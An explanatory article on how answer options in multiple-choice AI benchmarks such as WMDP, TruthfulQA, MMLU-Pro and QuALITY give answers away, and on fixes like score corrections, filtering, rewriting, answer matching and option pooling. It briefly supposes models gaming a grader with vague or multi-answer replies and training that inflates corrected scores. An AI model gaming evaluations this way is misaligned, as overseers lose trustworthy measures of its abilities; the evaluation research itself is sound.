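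Researchers often test unlearning by training the model further and checking whether its score recovers. A recovery may mean that the model still had the knowledge, or that it got better at taking the test. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), this further training raised accuracy on 21 of 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The correct option was the longest in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with some of the "recovered" knowledge being guesses based on option length.

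O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on deliberately false biology texts. They expected scores to fall further, but scores often rose. False texts shouldn't teach a model the right facts, so the researchers suspect the training made the models more attentive to biology in general and better at exploiting cues in the test.

A model's score may stay high after unlearning because the model uses shortcuts or because it still knows some of the answers. *SHRED* (2026) compares WMDP's right answers with the texts that researchers usually try to make a model forget. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers share even one long keyword with those texts. A model may have learned many of the other answers elsewhere and still know them after unlearning.

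Shortcuts matter more for weaker models near a cutoff than for strong models. If xAI used all 1,273 questions, Grok 4.20's 91% means that it got at least about 87% of the robust items right, even if it got every shortcut item right, so shortcuts can't explain its high score. In a draft policy, xAI (2025) gave 65% on WMDP-Bio as an example of a threshold. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on all the items, which is over that threshold, but 64.6% on the robust ones, which is just under it.

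On TruthfulQA, the same kind of inflation makes a model look safer than it is. If a developer trained a model to deny and hedge more without changing what it knows, its score could rise because the benchmark's true answers contain more denials and hedges than the false ones. Outside the benchmark, the model might tell a user that water can't boil below 100°C, which is false on a high mountain.

Namjoo and colleagues showed with small classifiers that training on TruthfulQA can teach this habit. When they trained the Llama-3.2-3B classifier on the 476 pairs with weaker cues, its accuracy on pairs whose false answer sounds like a true one rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs gave an average of 24.2%, so the improvement came from the weaker cues, not the smaller training set.

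## How should scores and tests change when the options give answers away?

O'Brien and colleagues set aside the WMDP-Bio items whose options gave the answer away. Testers can also keep every item and adjust the score, or change the options to give less away.

### Adjusting the score

Take the earlier model that scores 80% with the full prompt and 45% with only the options, and assume that every item has four options. The standard correction for guessing is the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that the model covers:

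(0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73.

This allows only for blind guessing, and the model can do better than that. A stricter correction supposes that it answers from the options alone whenever it doesn't use the question, which replaces 0.25 with its choices-only accuracy:

(0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.64.

The 0.64 is not the share of items that the model answers by reasoning about the question. The model got 38 items right only with the question and three right only without it, and it missed 55 items in all when the question was removed. The stricter correction is (38 − 3)/55, so it doesn't depend on how the model answered the 42 items that it got right both times. Depending on how it answered those, the model used the question for anywhere from 38 to all 80 of its right answers. The standard correction can't narrow this range either, because it uses only the full-prompt score and the number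 of options.

The stricter correction can also produce misleading comparisons. A second model that scores 78% with the full prompt and 30% without the question has a corrected score of (0.78 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.69, higher than the first model's. If the first model does better without the question because its broader knowledge lets it infer the question from the options, that knowledge lowers its corrected score. A developer could also raise a model's corrected score by training it to decline to answer whenever the question is missing.

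The result also depends on the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a full-prompt score of 80% becomes 0.74 if the baseline is the choices-only score of prompted Qwen3-4B (23%), and 0.66 if it is the choices-only score of the trained version (41%). It is safer to publish the full-prompt and choices-only scores side by side, as Wang and colleagues recommend, along with the number of items the model got right both with and without the question.

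### Dropping the items that models solve without the question

If we drop the 45 items that the model solved from the options alone, its score falls to 69% on the other 55. The score may have fallen because the dropped items were easier, rather than because their options gave the answers away.

Balepur and colleagues show how much the conclusion depends on which items a tester drops. They averaged the accuracy of ten models given the full prompt for up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. They then split the items in two ways. The first split was by whether a majority vote of three models had solved the item from the options alone. The second was by whether their toolkit, BenchMarker, had labelled the item as having a shortcut, which also requires that the models failed to guess the question.

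| Benchmark | Solved from the options | Not solved | Labelled as a shortcut | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 89.9% | 85.3% | 85% | 88% |
| HellaSwag | 81.0% | 63.0% | 74% | 79% |
| MMLU | 82.3% | 76.5% | 76% | 80% |
| SuperGPQA | 55.8% | 45.0% | 53% | 47% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.9% | 49.9% | 60% | 78% |
| Average of all 12 | 81.2% | 70.3% | 73% | 77% |

Models do much better on the items they can solve from the options alone, so dropping those items lowers the score, which suggests that giveaways had inflated it. But models do slightly worse on the items labelled as shortcuts, so dropping only those would slightly raise the average. If each item, rather than each benchmark, counts equally, accuracy is 77% on both labelled and unlabelled items.

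The difference comes from items where the models correctly guessed the missing question, and most TruthfulQA items are of this kind. If a model can guess a question from its options, the question is probably about something familiar, so we should expect the model to do well on it with the full prompt.

The lower accuracy on labelled items doesn't prove that shortcuts are harmless. Questions that models can't guess may be unusual and hard, so a shortcut could raise accuracy on them and accuracy could still be below average. To measure a shortcut's effect, testers need to compare the same item with and without the shortcut.

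Badly written items affected the ranking of the ten models more than items with shortcuts did. Dropping the items labelled as having shortcuts didn't change the ranking, even though the top four models were within two points of each other. Dropping items with at least two writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible distractors, moved some models by up to two places, more than dropping the same number of random items did.

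Filtering also creates problems. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) filtered QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, by removing every question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the article. This removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions. Blind guessing would have removed 15.6%, so some questions were probably removed only because models guessed correctly. Qwen3-8B, which wasn't used for filtering, still scored 33% on the remaining questions without the article, against 25% by chance. Llama 3.3 similarly beat chance on WMDP-Bio Robust. A filtered benchmark should therefore be tested with a model that wasn't used to filter it, because the models that were used will score low on the remaining questions.

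Wang and colleagues reduced 4,432 candidate items to a medical benchmark of 1,000 through very strict filtering and repairs. Models score 12.33% on it from the options alone and 5.21% when they also have the question text but no image. Random guessing would score around 20% or more, so removing the cues can't fully explain either result. The selection evidently favoured items that such models get wrong. The researchers call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free.

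Full-prompt accuracy on the 1,000 items is only 26.59%, perhaps partly because some items are faulty. A panel of medical experts examined 70 errors from a development set and attributed 29 to problems with the item or its data. Selecting items that models fail is a good way to collect hard items, but it also collects faulty ones.

### Rewriting the options

Rewriting an item can remove a cue without discarding the item. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, and picked the car engine because it didn't belong in a kitchen. The missing question asked which could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat.

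Guides to writing test items advise making all the options similar in kind. Balepur and colleagues followed this advice by replacing the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer. Without the question, the model now chose the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other three apply heat or preserve things.

The model still chose by finding the odd one out, but this no longer led it to the right option. Almost any four options will have an odd one out in some respect. This kind of repair works across a benchmark only if the odd one out is right no more often than chance, and a demonstration with one item and one model can't show that.

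Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 508 pairs of original and edited items. They looked for three kinds of cue and had GPT-5.4 suggest small edits to the options. They kept an edit only if it preserved the medical content and the right answer. For example, to hide a long right option, they lengthened one or two distractors until at least one was longer than the right option by five or more characters. They then ran 17 model configurations on both versions with the full prompt, 20 times each.

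| Cue in the original item | Pairs | Average change in accuracy | Change for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points | −1.8 points |
| Only the right option has a phrase about place, direction, source or similar | 101 | −4.77 points | −0.5 points |
| Distractors contain conspicuous words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points | −1.4 points |

Because the models had the question and the image, these results are evidence that the models relied on the cues, not just that they could use them. The effect varied a lot between models. Lengthening the distractors lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score by 10.7 points, while the change for GPT-5.4 was small enough to be due to chance.

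The wrong answers are also consistent with models favouring long options. Models chose the lengthened distractors 9.47 points more often and the other distractors 2.87 points less often. But a longer distractor may also be more specific and more plausible, so the researchers shortened the right option in the same 306 items, left the distractors unchanged and gave the models only the options. The models then chose the right option 6.79 points less often. For 21 items whose text stayed the same, the change was only 0.27 points.

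The 6.58-point drop combines two effects. Models lose the help the cue gave them on the original items, and those that still follow it are misled, because the longest option is wrong in the edited items. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the cue inflated the original scores. Making all the options equally long would give a better estimate of that.

The effect on the whole benchmark is also much smaller than 6.58 points, because the right option is longer than every distractor in 1,664 items, about 22% of the total. Even if editing all of these had the same average effect, a model's overall score would fall by only about 1.4 points.

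The researchers repeated the choices-only test after editing two of the three cues. One was the length of the right options, which they shortened. The other was conspicuous distractors, where models chose the right option 3.01 points less often after the edits. These changes show that the cues became weaker, but not whether the models fell to chance. The results for the third cue, phrases about place and direction, come from the full prompt.

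A repair like this removes only the cue the tester thought of. For example, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag's options alone than on HellaSwag's, but a trained model did better. To find out whether a repair removed the information, and not just one way of using it, testers need to train a new model on the repaired options.

Rewritten items also need checking. Of 375 items that GPT-5.4 rewrote to hide a long right option, 306 passed the researchers' checks. In a sample of 150 edits of all three kinds, reviewers judged 142 medically valid. Less restricted rewriting does worse. Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA items. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had a new error.

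### Removing the options

A more radical fix is to remove the options. In a method Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then compares this answer with the reference answer, usually the right option from the original item. On the finite-field item, the model would have no odd one out to pick, so it would have to find the zeros itself. The second model would accept "x = 2 and x = 3" as equivalent to "2, 3".

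The second model, called the matcher, doesn't need to know how to solve the problem, so its job is easier than that of a language model that judges an answer without a reference. To see how much easier, Chandak and colleagues used MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a program can check written answers. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems, then compared the grades from several methods with the program's grades, problem by problem. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

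| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, choosing the most probable option text | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had chosen the right option but had not answered correctly without the options. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the two methods often disagreed about individual problems. The average score on a repaired test can therefore be believable even when credit goes to the wrong items.

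No program can check most answers to MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so two of the researchers graded nearly 1,600 written answers from four models by hand. Small recent matchers agreed with a human grader almost as often as the two humans agreed with each other, and larger matchers agreed as often as the humans did. Ordinary multiple-choice scores agreed with the human grades much less.

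The human graders also compared each answer with the reference, as the matcher does, so high agreement shows that the matcher does this task well. The low agreement for multiple choice shows that choosing an answer and producing one are different skills, but shortcuts may not explain all of the difference. For example, a person can recognise the name of an organ in a list without being able to recall it.

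Switching methods also changed the rankings of 17 models. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best scored about 60%. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose were trained more for conversation, where users don't supply options. If they are right, a model can fall in the rankings even if it never relied on cues in the options.

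The biggest drawback of removing the options is that many questions depend on them. "Which of the following is correct?" makes no sense alone, and many other questions have several good answers until the options narrow them down. The researchers could use only 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, and they report that filtering removed more than half of the data overall. The remaining MMLU-Pro questions include far fewer from law, psychology and history, so the filtered benchmark tests a different mix of subjects.

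Grading 17 models with a matcher had no higher computing costs than giving them the multiple-choice version, because models write longer replies when they have options. They often solve the problem first, then start again if their answer isn't among the options.

Without options, there is no choices-only accuracy to measure again. But matching can't prevent a model from repeating an answer it memorised in training, and a model might game the matcher by writing a vague answer or listing several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues did not test this kind of gaming. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with the matcher arouses suspicion.

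### Pooling and borrowing options

Adding more options lowers the score from blind guessing, but the new options can introduce cues and errors. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right option rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the right option is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a distractor. GPT-5, working alone, found shortcuts in 12% of the items in each benchmark. Because lucky guesses are rarer with ten options, the unchanged rate doesn't show that the items improved.

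Eltahir and colleagues make a test harder without writing any new options. They take several questions about the same passage, image or topic and put all their options into one list. The model must then match each question to an answer, using each option at most once. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 options. A random guesser gets all five right with probability

1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1 in 1.9 million,

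compared with 1 in 1,024 when each question has its own four options.

If a model recognises the right answer, and no other option in the pool is also right, the extra options shouldn't affect it. The researchers therefore interpret the drop in accuracy as "elimination credit", meaning points that a model gained by ruling out the few wrong options written for each question. In their experiments, 18 models answered directly, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. These are some of the results:

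| Model | QuALITY, separate | QuALITY, pooled | MMLU-Pro, separate | MMLU-Pro, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 72.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.2% | 47.4% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 42.6% | 25.0% |

The longer prompt doesn't seem to cause the drop. When all the wrong options in the QuALITY pools were replaced with right answers from unrelated groups, every model scored at least as well as with separate items, even though the prompts had just as many options.

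Calling the whole drop "elimination credit" still overstates how much of it comes from elimination. A model that understands the passage imperfectly will make more mistakes among 20 plausible options than among four, even if it always uses the question. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost about four points on QuALITY, and its extra errors came from choosing options that belonged to other questions. When it chose one of a question's own four options, it was right 90.2% of the time, nearly the same as its 91.6% with separate items.

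Pooling also leaves the original cues in place. In the QuALITY pools, models chose one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20% by chance. They can evidently tell which options belong to which question. A model could therefore narrow the pool to those four, then pick the longest or the odd one out.

Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions when they removed the passages and images, so they didn't measure choices-only accuracy again. Without the article, models lost 56% of their accuracy on separate QuALITY items and 49% on pooled ones, so pooling didn't make the scores depend more on the article. A closer equivalent of a choices-only test would be to give a model the 20 options without the questions and ask it to pick the five right answers.

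Pools do allow a useful extra test of whether models check the options against the question. The researchers deleted the right answers to two of the five questions in each group and told the models to write "none" if an answer was missing. Seven of the eight open models still gave an answer to at least 87% of the unanswerable questions. The rate fell for every model in separate items that listed "none of these" as an option, so part of the problem is that models don't readily answer "none" when it isn't a listed option.

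The main danger of pooling options from several questions is that an option written as wrong for one question may be right for another. Three screening models found a second right answer for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 52.0% of all groups completely right, and 56.2% of the groups without such questions.

Borrowing options from questions that don't share a passage can be much riskier. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) took 12,000 Turkish exam questions with five options each and added five more options to each from other questions in the same subject section. A language model chose the additions from a list of candidates. It was instructed to avoid options that were also right, but had to choose five even if none was suitable.

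On 981 questions tested in both their original and changed forms, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. Correcting both scores for chance gives 92.1% and 81.2%, so the different number of options doesn't explain the gap. The model answered 115 questions wrong that it had got right in their original form, and on 102 of them it chose a borrowed option.

Many of those borrowed options may have been correct. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal and the answer is "trout", then "eagle", borrowed from another biology question, would also be correct. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions that a keyword rule identified as negative, like this one, and by 5.9 points on the others.

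Two reviewers examined 200 of the 12,000 questions. One found more than one defensible answer in 47 questions, and the other found 31 such questions and left another 25 unresolved. These counts are rough, because the reviewers saw each other's answers when correcting their own and Bayram couldn't establish whether they had used AI tools. But the counts are too high to treat the ten-point drop as the effect of removing shortcuts. The order of the options also changed, which may account for some of the drop.

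The borrowed options were also shorter than the original ones, averaging 18 characters instead of 24, which could be a new cue. A model biased toward longer options would tend to choose the borrowed ones less often. Bayram's main results include no choices-only scores, so we don't know whether the ten options give away more or less about the answer than the original five.

He proposes allowing fewer than five additions and rejecting a question when too few options are definitely wrong. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* did measure choices-only accuracy after its more selective borrowing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below chance, which means that even those options carried information about the answer.
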